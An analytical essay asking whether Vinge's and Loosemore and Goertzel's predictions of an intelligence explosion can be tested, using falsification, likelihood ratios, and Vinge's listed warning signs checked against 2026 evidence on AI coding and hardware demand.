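# Whether Vinge's and Goertzel's accounts of an intelligence explosion can be tested by the scientific method

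## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does it mean to test a claim?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they far surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. Writers today often use it more narrowly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of an intelligence explosion, follows Chan and colleagues in applying the term to the automation of AI research. In this process, AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up until years of advances happen within months.

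People disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and about whether predictions of one can be tested. Such predictions can seem more like prophecy than science because they concern a single, unprecedented future event. Whether they can be tested depends on exactly what they claim and on what testing a claim involves.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest takes only a few lines, which the philosopher David Chalmers treats as the basic argument of the whole subject (Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes them at the outset). In steps:

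1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on.
4. The repetition carries machine intelligence far beyond the human level, and people need never invent anything again, provided that the first machine is docile enough to explain how to control it.

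The early steps follow almost directly from the definition, since a machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task also outperforms engineers at engineering. The repetition is doubtful because the definition doesn't fix how much better each machine will be than the last, or how long each will take to design. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for ability, the second 150 and the third 175, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. If each machine were instead 50% more able than its predecessor and took half as long to design, ability would grow without limit, and the whole infinite series would take only twice as long as the first redesign. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he was assuming something about how quickly design gets harder, which is an empirical question that the definition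 doesn't settle.

The argument also leaves open whether anybody can build the first machine. Good separately forecast that it was more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed forecast does not refute the argument, which contains no premise about when the machine would appear.

### Two predictions

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a prize-winning science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

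Ben Goertzel researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), he and fellow researcher Richard Loosemore argued that an intelligence explosion will very likely follow once somebody creates such a machine. Their claim does not include a date.

Vinge's forecast will have been wrong if nobody has created a greater-than-human intelligence by the start of 2031, even if someone creates one later. Loosemore and Goertzel's claim sets no deadline, so events would contradict it only if someone built the AGI and no explosion followed.

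### Arrival, speed and aftermath

A prediction of an intelligence explosion usually combines several claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another. *Arrival* is the claim that the posthuman transition will happen, meaning that a world run by humans will become one run by more intelligent beings, whether machines or altered humans. *Speed* concerns how long the transition takes once it has begun. *Aftermath* concerns what the world is like afterward, including whether people could understand it.

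Someone can accept the claim of arrival and remain undecided about the rest. Vinge (2005), in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, described the singularity as "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely non-catastrophic future. He distinguished two scenarios by speed. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He compared any warning to the signs that precede an avalanche or an earthquake.

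Vinge defines a hard takeoff as one that comes without warning, so a year without signs of one is very weak evidence against it. A soft takeoff would give researchers years of observations, but its start and end would be hard to pinpoint. Neither term covers the wide gap between four days and several years, and a transition that packs years of advances into months could well fall in that gap.

Claims about the aftermath of an intelligence explosion are odder, because some of them concern the limits of human knowledge. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. In 1993 Vinge described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". By 2005 he claimed only that what lies beyond it is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. This is a much milder claim, because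 it allows that people may still know something about that future.

### Falsification

The best-known account of testing comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A scientist proposes a conjecture, derives a prediction from it, and checks the prediction against observation. If the prediction fails, the observation has falsified the conjecture and the scientist tries another. Otherwise, the scientist keeps testing the conjecture. Popper concluded that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks this is a bad criterion, and his *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025) collects cases where it fails.

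Some forecasts are easy to falsify. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts one from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A finite population the next day would refute the forecast, and the paper notes that the population was still finite a month before the predicted date.

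Without a date, the prediction of an intelligence explosion cannot be falsified, because no observation made in any particular year could contradict "an intelligence explosion will happen some day". Norton gives a parallel from physics. Physicists hold that all electrons have spin one half, and one exception would falsify that. But the claim that an exception exists somewhere is unfalsifiable, since nobody can inspect every electron. By the same reasoning, "no intelligence explosion will ever happen" is falsifiable, because a single explosion would refute it. A strict follower of Popper would therefore have to call the sceptic's claim scientific and the believer's unscientific, although both concern the same event. This seems a good reason to doubt that falsification is all there is to testing.

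### Auxiliary assumptions

Even with dates and measurements, a hypothesis can be difficult to test, because hardly any hypothesis yields a prediction on its own. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which are further premises that connect it to something people can check. To predict Mercury's path from Newton's theory of gravity, for example, astronomers also need a list of the bodies pulling on the planet. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers kept the theory and added an unseen planet, Vulcan, to the list. Observers did not find Vulcan when they expected to, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the anomaly. But as Norton points out, the failure to find Vulcan could not rule out every Newtonian explanation, because there might always be another that nobody had thought of.

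Predictions about machine intelligence have the same structure. To get from his argument to a date, Good had to assume how soon people would learn to build the first machine. When the century ended, a defender could drop that assumption and keep the argument. This is legitimate in itself. The astronomers who proposed Vulcan also kept their theory, but they replaced one checkable assumption with another and accepted the risk that the planet would not be there. A defender who only moves the date back, without saying what else should be visible in the meantime, takes no such risk.

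### Likelihood ratios

A less strict method measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose the lights go out in a house at night. Either a fuse has blown or the whole street has lost power, and past experience in this house suggests a fuse is twice as likely. The householder looks next door and sees dark windows. In a power cut, those windows would be dark nine times out of ten, because the neighbours sometimes light a lantern. With a blown fuse, they would be dark three times out of ten, when the neighbours are out. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3 in favour of a power cut. Multiplying the initial odds of a power cut, 1 to 2, by 3 gives 3 to 2, so its probability rises from about 33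 per cent to 60 per cent.

The householder's own dark kitchen doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses, because it was certain under both and so its ratio is 1. A lit window next door would have been strong evidence against a power cut, with a ratio of 0.1 to 0.7, but would not have falsified it. A dark house on the other side would multiply the odds by 3 again, but only if those neighbours' habits are independent of the first family's. If the two families are at the same party, the second dark house adds almost no evidence.

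Good was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when Turing was breaking wartime ciphers. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Turing used such ratios to distinguish between hypotheses. Turing measured the logarithm of the ratio in units he named bans. Good thought the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can register was about a tenth of a ban, or perhaps half that, while the neighbours' dark windows provide nearly five tenths of a ban.

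### Why a test needs a rival

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so whether rapid progress in AI supports the prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on the alternative. Rapid progress is strong evidence for an explosion if the alternative is that AI will never improve much. It may be very weak evidence if the alternative is *levelling off*, in which progress slows and no explosion occurs, because a curve that flattens later can climb steeply first. Steady exponential growth is another alternative, and one problem that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* treats mathematically is how early an observer could tell such growth from real acceleration.

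Comparing hypotheses can also keep us from rejecting one unfairly, because an observation that is improbable under a hypothesis can still count in its favour if it is even more improbable under the rival.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has gone further and proposed replacing falsifiability with comparison as the criterion of testability. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that Sober's restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are much too weak. This is a serious worry for forecasts about AI, because someone free to choose the auxiliary assumptions can easily make two scenarios yield different predictions, and comparing those predictions may then test the assumptions rather than the scenarios.

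### The objection

The householder could assign probabilities to the dark windows because there had been many earlier evenings. There are no earlier intelligence explosions to count. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper sceptical of the dangers attributed to AI, put the number of recorded instances of what Good described at "exactly zero" as of November 2025, sixty years after he described it. Forecasters therefore have to take their probabilities from models and analogies, and much of the dispute is about whether those models and analogies are any good.

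There may be no second intelligence explosion to learn from. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need make, the explosion would change the conditions that produced it, and nobody could restore them to repeat it. A single explosion would also do little to show which forecasters to trust. If one had given it a probability of 90 per cent and another 30 per cent, the likelihood ratio between them after it happened would be 3, which is only modest evidence in favour of the first.

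Witnesses to an intelligence explosion might also fail to understand it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes a 1983 essay in which Vinge held that people could see into the transition no better than into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, and expected the world to pass far beyond human understanding. If he was right, the witnesses could not describe the outcome well enough to compare it with anyone's prediction. In a hard takeoff, they would also have only about four days to record what happened.

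The strongest form of the objection is that no evidence could ever force a believer or a sceptic to change their mind, because an intelligence explosion has not been observed, may not be repeatable, and may be incomprehensible to the people who would have to judge it. Some critics reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, draws on Popper's criticism of supposed laws of history and concludes that predictions of the singularity are not scientific "by any means".

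The parts of the objection affect claims about arrival, speed and aftermath differently. Incomprehensibility is mainly a problem for claims about the aftermath, because a person could notice that a machine makes more discoveries than every laboratory on Earth without understanding its physics. Yet the public statements of 2025 suggest that even arrival may not be obvious to everyone. In February Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes both and asks whether AI has in fact crossed such a threshold. By the end of the year, *Humanity in the Age of AI* had reported its count of zero. These are opposite readings of much the same period, and further observation will not settle which is right until the parties agree on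 what would mark the start of a takeoff.

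## What did Vinge predict, and what would count against it?

Unlike most forecasters of an intelligence explosion, Vinge repeatedly wrote down what he would expect to see if he was wrong. He began in his 1993 essay and added to the list in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Most of these signs have had time to appear, so anyone can now check for them, though several are poor tests of his forecast.

### The argument of 1993

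Vinge's 1993 essay argues roughly as follows:

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and will go on doing so.
2. Within a few decades it will therefore match the raw power of the human brain, and then exceed it.
3. With enough hardware, people will create a greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of four routes. A computer may become superhumanly intelligent. A large network may do so together with its users. Interfaces may join people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists may improve the brain itself.
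4. The new intelligence will drive progress faster than people could, and will create still more intelligent beings in less time.
5. Nobody will be able to stop this, because each advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever makes it first.

The second step depends on how powerful the brain is, which nobody knew. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop where researchers disagreed about it. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, so that computers might be behind by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of a thousand takes 15 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes 50, so computers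 would match the brain in 2007 or in 2042. Vinge's dates therefore depended on an auxiliary assumption about neurons as well as on the hardware curve. He conceded that if the most pessimistic group was right, there might never be a singularity.

He also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so machine minds would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He did not say how long this delay would be.

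His main support for the fourth step, the runaway, is an analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals. This is a reasonable argument for one large jump but a much weaker one for a series of jumps, because people did not use their advantage over natural selection to produce cleverer people, who then produced cleverer ones still.

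### Two deadlines

In the essay's abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the essay at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, so the thirty years ran out at the end of March 2023. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023), a commentary, also takes 2023 as the deadline.

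In the body of the essay, Vinge went further and predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To fix the dates of his prediction, Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The claim that the means would exist within thirty years is hard to check even in hindsight. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029 from chips that were on sale in 2023, a defender can say that the means existed on time but nobody had worked out how to use them. The claim that superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years is easier to check, and it failed. The window that closes in 2030 has four years left.

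Vinge kept to that window. In 2003 he called it reasonable. In *Signs of the Singularity* (2008) he stood by 2030, provided that no "showstopping" catastrophe intervened. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) answered yes to friends who had asked whether the singularity was on schedule. He thus took a real risk of being wrong, although a defender could excuse a failed prediction by stretching the exception for catastrophes to cover, say, a recession.

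A bigger difficulty is that Vinge said he would be "surprised" by a miss but never gave a probability, and how much a miss should count against him depends on that probability. Suppose he gave the window 90 per cent and a rival forecaster gave it 30 per cent. If 2030 passes without a singularity, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 to 0.7, or 7 to 1 in the rival's favour. If Vinge meant only 70 per cent, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.7, or a little over 2 to 1.

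### Scenarios and symptoms

In April 2005, Vinge told a conference of computing professionals how to avoid foolish futurology (*Talk for USENIX'05*, 2005). He advised them not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and then watching for the symptoms of each. He admitted that no set of scenarios covers every possible surprise.

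Vinge based three of his own scenarios on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A disaster might destroy semiconductor technology and end this growth. The growth might level off, leaving programmers to maintain old software forever. Or it might continue long enough to produce our posthuman successors. A fourth scenario, in which governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere, did not depend on how hardware developed.

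This advice counts against his own dates, since he had based them largely on one trend. By 2008 he was writing that using trends for outright forecasting is "asking for embarrassment". Gizmodo's *Moore's Law Won't Create The Singularity On Its Own* reported that he came to think hardware growth alone would not produce superhuman intelligence in a reasonable time. The advice is still good as a method of testing, because it supplies the rival hypotheses that a likelihood ratio needs. But the hardware curve alone may not distinguish the scenarios until it bends, so an observer needs other symptoms to tell them apart early.

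The first symptom of failure Vinge named, in 1993, was a levelling-off in hardware performance. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected this in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. In that case there would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

In notes written in 2003 and printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge said he had overlooked the best argument against his prediction, which was that people might have all the hardware they needed and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. Nearly all the signs he later gave that the prediction was failing concern software. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* lists three: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too weak to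 support radical hardware research.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, combined these into a story about an "Age of Failed Dreams". Software is still produced through software engineering, and projects that try to use increasingly powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. Customers then stop asking for better hardware that nobody can use, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails, even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research stagnates as a result. In the story, the singularity still has not happened by 2040.

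### The logarithmic rule

The 2003 notes also contain a rule that Vinge called "semi-whimsical", Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. According to the rule, the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system rises in direct proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. In symbols,

E = k × log₁₀ H

where E is the maximum effectiveness of the software, H is the effectiveness of the hardware and k is a constant. The base-10 logarithm of a million is 6 and that of a billion is 9. Raising hardware from a million units to a billion, a thousandfold improvement, therefore raises effectiveness from 6k to 9k, which is only half as much again. To double it from 6k to 12k would take a trillion units.

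Software might waste hardware in this way because of how problems scale. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier points out that doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time needed to solve it. A program that must handle ever larger problems can therefore use a great deal of extra speed to solve only slightly larger ones.

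The figure of one half depends on the unit used to measure hardware. If the new unit is a thousand of the old ones, the same improvement takes hardware from a thousand units to a million, the logarithm goes from 3 to 6, and effectiveness doubles. But each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount to effectiveness whatever the unit.

Under this rule, effectiveness therefore rises steadily when compute, the computing power available to AI systems, grows exponentially. If compute doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, which adds 3k to effectiveness. The next twenty years add another 3k, so effectiveness plotted against time is a straight line. People would see software improve every year, and might not notice how much hardware each improvement required until the growth in hardware slowed. Faster progress during an investment boom would not refute the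 rule either, because the extra spending would make compute grow faster and the line steeper.

Evidence against the rule would have to show gains that increase from year to year while compute keeps growing at the same exponential rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by the maker of the Claude models, contains figures of about the right kind. In March 2024, the company's best model could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, a newer model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, another could complete tasks of 12 hours. The gain was 86 minutes in the first year and 630 in the second, more than seven times as much. If effectiveness means task length, the rule implies that the logarithm of compute also rose more than seven times as much in the second year. If compute had grown fourfold in the first year,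 it would have had to grow about 26,000-fold in the second. No company expands its computing power nearly that fast, so on this measure the rule looks false.

But someone could equally well measure effectiveness by the number of times task length doubles. By that measure, the gain was about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second, and the rule easily holds. A defender could also say that the rule limits only the maximum effectiveness, and that software was well below that maximum in 2024 and was catching up. Vinge did not say how to measure effectiveness, so we can't decide between these readings, and the rule is too vague to score.

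Progress could run away even if the rule were true. Suppose that better software speeds up hardware research, so that the growth rate of hardware (H) is proportional to the effectiveness of software (E). Then the logarithm of H rises at a rate proportional to itself, so both it and E grow exponentially. The third symptom in the 2005 talk, software too weak to support radical hardware research, is therefore more important than the rule itself, because the feedback cannot start without that support.

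### The signs against the record

Vinge also named symptoms he expected to see if the singularity was approaching. The table lists these symptoms and his signs of "no singularity". "Met" means that what he described has happened, and "failed" means that it has not happened when it should have. A failed sign of "no singularity" therefore counts in favor of his forecast.

| Sign | Named in | Would point to | Verdict, December 2026 |
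|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s | 1993 | No singularity | Failed |
| Software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware | 2003 | No singularity | Too vague |
| Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly | 2005, 2007 | No singularity | Too vague |
| Demand for better hardware falls | 2005, 2007 | No singularity | Failed so far |
| Software creation stays with software engineering | 2007 | No singularity | Failing at leading laboratories, open elsewhere |
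| Automation replaces higher- and higher-level jobs | 1993 | Singularity | Met in software |
| True technological unemployment arrives | 1993 | Singularity | Open |
| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Singularity | Too vague |
| Programming becomes a matter of training or teaching | 2005 | Singularity | Met |

The hardware sign came closest to appearing around 2005. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) noted that manufacturers were putting several processors on each chip because they were getting diminishing returns from making one processor faster. This, the contributor added, would make software harder to write, and some tasks are hard to divide among processors. But the main obstacle was heat, not the failure to automate design that Vinge had predicted, and total computing power kept growing. In 2010 Vinge reported that the largest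 machines had passed a petaflop, a thousand trillion operations per second, and seemed to be following Moravec's projection.

The continued growth was never strong evidence for a singularity. Vinge reasoned that if machines could not think, engineers would soon be unable to design better chips. But people using ordinary design software went on designing better chips for decades, and they could have done so whether or not a machine mind was possible.

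Whether software engineers still create software depends on what counts as creating it. If it means writing the code, the change has been very fast. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75 per cent in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. These are leading laboratories, though, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cautions that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. It cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

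If creation also means deciding what to build and whether it works, engineers are still in charge. Anthropic found that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's figure for September. Outside the laboratories, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million pieces of work to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output and employment changed by less than the productivity gains would suggest. With AI agents, human review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

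Vinge seems to have expected a change in how software is made as well as in who makes it. In the USENIX talk he predicted "the end of software engineering", meaning that engineers would still plan some projects step by step but the most ambitious ones would outgrow that approach. He suggested that programming might come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching, and expected software to use computing resources far more wastefully than it did in 2005. In the 2003 notes he had listed applying biological models to massively parallel machines as one of the two trends most worth watching. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain. Their makers train them on thousands of chips working in parallel instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. This is probably his best prediction. It is also more specific than most of the others, and someone who expected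 software to remain a matter of careful engineering would not have made it.

Demand for hardware has risen, whereas in Vinge's 2007 story manufacturers slow down because nobody can make use of better chips. Anthropic considers that the next advances in AI may need more compute and energy than now exist, and lists the pace of chip manufacture among the things that could hold them back. If it did, hardware growth might slow much as it does in the Age of Failed Dreams, but because of short supply rather than weak demand, so slower growth alone would not show that Vinge's scenario was happening. The later stages of the 2007 story, such as the stagnation of materials research, were supposed to follow from a fall in demand that has not begun.

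Automation has moved up to more skilled work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Vinge expected productive work to become the domain of a steadily smaller elite, and a few engineers directing large amounts of machine labour fits that description fairly well. But he pointed out in 1993 that computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics programs had already taken over much of the drudgery. The trend began before his forecast, and most sceptics would also have expected it to continue, so it adds little support. The unemployment he predicted would be stronger evidence, but mass unemployment has not arrived, and Chen and Stratton found that the effects on employment were smaller than the gains in productivity.

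Two of the signs, software failures and the spread of ideas, are too vague to use. Vinge did not say how many software projects would fail or how badly, and the Long Now Foundation's summary of the 2007 talk mentions billion-dollar failures at the FBI and the US tax service that had already happened. He said the time a radical idea took to become familiar had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, but he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

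### From working software to a runaway

The signs of failure have mostly not appeared, which is evidence against the hypothesis that software would never make use of the hardware. This doesn't show that the singularity is coming, because it could still fail to happen for other reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of AI writing most of the code at leading laboratories by 2026 was 2 per cent if AI had stalled at software engineering, 50 per cent if AI will improve for a few more years and then level off, and 60 per cent if an intelligence explosion is coming. The observation that AI writes most of the code then favours an explosion over a stall by 30 to 1, but over a later levelling off by only 1.2 to 1. Other numbers would change the ratios, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that bring the second close to the first, because under either of the last two hypotheses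 AI should be good at programming by now.

Anthropic considers three futures, and in one of them today's exponential curves flatten. The company thinks this is unlikely because growth has not yet begun to slow in any capability it can measure, but that is weak evidence that the curves won't flatten later.

Vinge's lists hardly cover a third possibility, that machines reach roughly the human level across most kinds of work and then improve only slowly. This outcome falls between the Age of Failed Dreams, in which AI never reaches the human level, and the singularity, in which it goes far past it. Vinge dismissed the possibility in 1993, writing that if people could create human equivalence in a machine, there was "little doubt" that they could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. None of the signs he named would distinguish this outcome from the approach to a singularity, and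 it is perhaps the most important alternative to the singularity now that programming has not turned out to be the obstacle.

### What would count as superhuman?

The forecast would still be hard to judge at the end of 2030, because Vinge set no threshold for "superhuman" in 1993. The more loosely he defined a route, the easier it is to declare that it has succeeded. One route, for example, is an interface whose users "may reasonably be considered" superhumanly intelligent. But Vinge wrote in the same essay that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, the singularity had already happened when he wrote the essay. In the Accelerating Change talk, he also described humanity as a whole as a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

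By 2008 Vinge had five routes to superhuman intelligence, having added a world of embedded microprocessors that might "wake up" together. He thought the network route, in which humanity and its networks jointly become the superhuman being, would leave people the most room to argue about whether anything had happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already suggested that the singularity might occur without anyone noticing.

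In 2010 Vinge called the number of routes one of the strongest arguments for the singularity. Having several routes can make success more likely. If four routes each had a 30 per cent chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76 per cent. But Vinge's routes are not independent. In the essay, the first three depend largely on hardware, and in 2003 Vinge added that the biological route depended on it indirectly too. If all four succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30 per cent. A forecast with several routes to success is also harder to refute, since a critic has to show that every one of them failed.

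The 2007 talk defines the singularity much more strictly, as the creation of beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", after which events become unimaginable to us. A network of ordinary people would not obviously qualify, and neither would a machine that outperforms people only at certain tasks. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at speeding up code within a well-defined experiment. In April 2026 its best model made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. But speeding up code is only one dimension, and Claude's weakness in choosing research goals is enough to show that the singularity, as defined in 2007, has not happened.

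The strict definition has the opposite fault, because the forecast would remain unfulfilled as long as people kept even one trivial advantage. A fair test would need a definition between the two, such as a list of intellectual tasks on which machines must outperform the best people, and a judge whom both sides accept. Both sides would have to agree on the list and the judge before the end of 2030, because afterwards each would know which definition made it right.

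## What did Goertzel predict, and what would count against it?

Goertzel predicted that an explosion will very likely follow the first human-level AGI, but unlike Vinge he did not attach a deadline to his prediction. To judge it, an observer has to know which machines count as human-level AGI, how large an improvement counts as an explosion, and how long to wait for one. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote a good deal about the first two but very little about the third.

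### The seed AGI

Loosemore and Goertzel say an intelligence explosion requires a "seed AGI" that understands its own design and can think "analytically and imaginatively" about improving intelligent systems. A machine just clever enough to be a general household servant would not qualify, since plenty of people could not do AI research either. If only such machines existed, there would be "growth as usual", because the pace would still depend on human thought. The explosion begins when a seed AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". In the 2011 online version, Loosemore and Goertzel required more, a machine "capable of competing with the best that the human intellect can achieve", but they left that phrase out of the printed chapter.

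In a commentary published with the chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop objected that people do not understand their own design and might build an AGI without understanding its design either. The AGI might be a huge neural network, for example, with no program that anyone could read. He argued that it was therefore only an assumption that the AGI would understand itself.

This objection is still strong, because today's leading systems are neural networks. But it weakens the prediction less than Bishop supposed. Engineers can't explain most of a neural network's individual judgements, yet they improve these networks every year because they know how to train and test them. A machine could improve its successors in the same way. If so, Loosemore and Goertzel were wrong to call self-understanding the "one absolute prerequisite". An explosion started by a machine that did not understand itself would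 refute that claim but fulfil the rest of their prediction.

Bishop also thought that a team of AGIs was more likely to set off the explosion than a single machine. Loosemore and Goertzel would probably agree, since they expected engineers to copy the first AGI many times. But a team makes the start of the explosion harder to date. If a thousand programs each do part of a researcher's job alongside human staff, there may be no particular day on which a qualified AGI first exists.

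### How fast is explosive?

By an intelligence explosion, Loosemore and Goertzel meant a rise from the human level (1H) to between 100H and 1,000H. No existing measure of general intelligence extends that far, so they used the pace of discovery as a rough guide. In a 1,000H world, the next thousand years of science and technology might arrive in one year. They also borrowed Chalmers's point that the argument requires only some quantity that correlates with practical ability and that greater ability can increase further.

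Bishop rightly complained that they were reluctant to define an explosive rate. They asked whether a climb to 1,000H that took a century would count, saw "no need to rush to judgment", and decided it would still be "an explosion of sorts". A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so a century allows ten years for each. At the pace of Moore's law, ten doublings take twenty years. On this definition, an explosion could be a fifth as fast as ordinary hardware progress. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, in which they predicted the "rapid emergence" of dramatically superhuman intelligences.

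They also imagined a first AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence and another that takes two months. At constant rates, the slower machine would reach 1,000H in about fifty years and the faster one in about twenty months. Loosemore and Goertzel thought the underlying processes would differ only slightly between the two cases, but testing the prediction would take thirty times as long with the slower machine.

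Bishop's own evidence about speed was weak. He pointed out that the only known case of one intelligence creating another, which he presumed would succeed, had taken some 50,000 years, but nobody was trying to create one for nearly all of that time.

The loose rate also helps explain Goertzel's confidence. In an October 2010 essay, which the think tank IEET also published, he wrote that a hard takeoff was possible but that he did not know how to estimate its odds with any high confidence. Five months later, he and Loosemore wrote that the likelihood of a transition from AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". The two statements are consistent because an explosion in their sense need not be a hard takeoff. A century of steady improvement would also count, so the claim they were nearly certain of is a weak one.

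### The limiting factors

Most of the chapter responds to objections. The futurist Anders Sandberg had posted a list of seven things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and Loosemore and Goertzel answered them in turn, taking economic growth and investment together. The online version also answers an objection about quantum computing that they dropped from the printed version. Each answer depends on a premise that some observation could contradict.

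| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working AGI would attract money in any economy, and governments would compete to improve it | A working AGI whose owners cannot raise the money to improve it |
| Slow experiments | More intelligence would find faster ways to experiment | Research that barely speeds up when much more intelligence is available |
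| Software complexity | The AGI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware | An AGI that can improve neither |
| Hardware requirements | A shortage of machines would slow only the early stages | Copies of the AGI that stay scarce even after it has worked on hardware for years |
| Bandwidth | AGIs could divide up the research, and each could think faster before its internal links became a problem | AGIs that sit idle while they wait to communicate |
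| Light-speed delays | Neurons are so slow that electronics leaves plenty of room for improvement | Delays that stop the speedup well short of a hundredfold |
| Need for quantum computing (2011 only) | There is no evidence for it, and it would only postpone the explosion | Evidence that human-level intelligence needs a kind of computing nobody can build |

Events so far have supported the premise about investment. AGI research was short of money when Loosemore and Goertzel were writing, and they considered whether a "permanent winter" might prevent anyone from building a prototype. They expected an investment boom like the one that lifted the internet in the late 1990s. That boom has come before AGI, whereas their argument is about what investors would do after AGI arrived. They imagined whole national economies turning to the project, as in the Apollo programme. If companies are already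 spending nearly all they can when AGI arrives, it will increase spending less than that comparison suggests.

In the online version, they also considered the idea that human intelligence relies on a form of computation beyond known physics. They thought this verged on mysticism, because arguably no scientific data could ever "validate or refute" it. It seems fair to hold their own prediction to the same standard.

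### Slow experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel conceded that nobody can fully understand the problem of slow experiments in advance. An AGI would need a hardware laboratory to develop faster chips, and some physical processes can't be sped up by running several at once. But they argued that a smarter experimenter might not need to wait for the slow process. For example, instead of watching a silicon crystal grow, an AGI might get the same information from a small, quick experiment.

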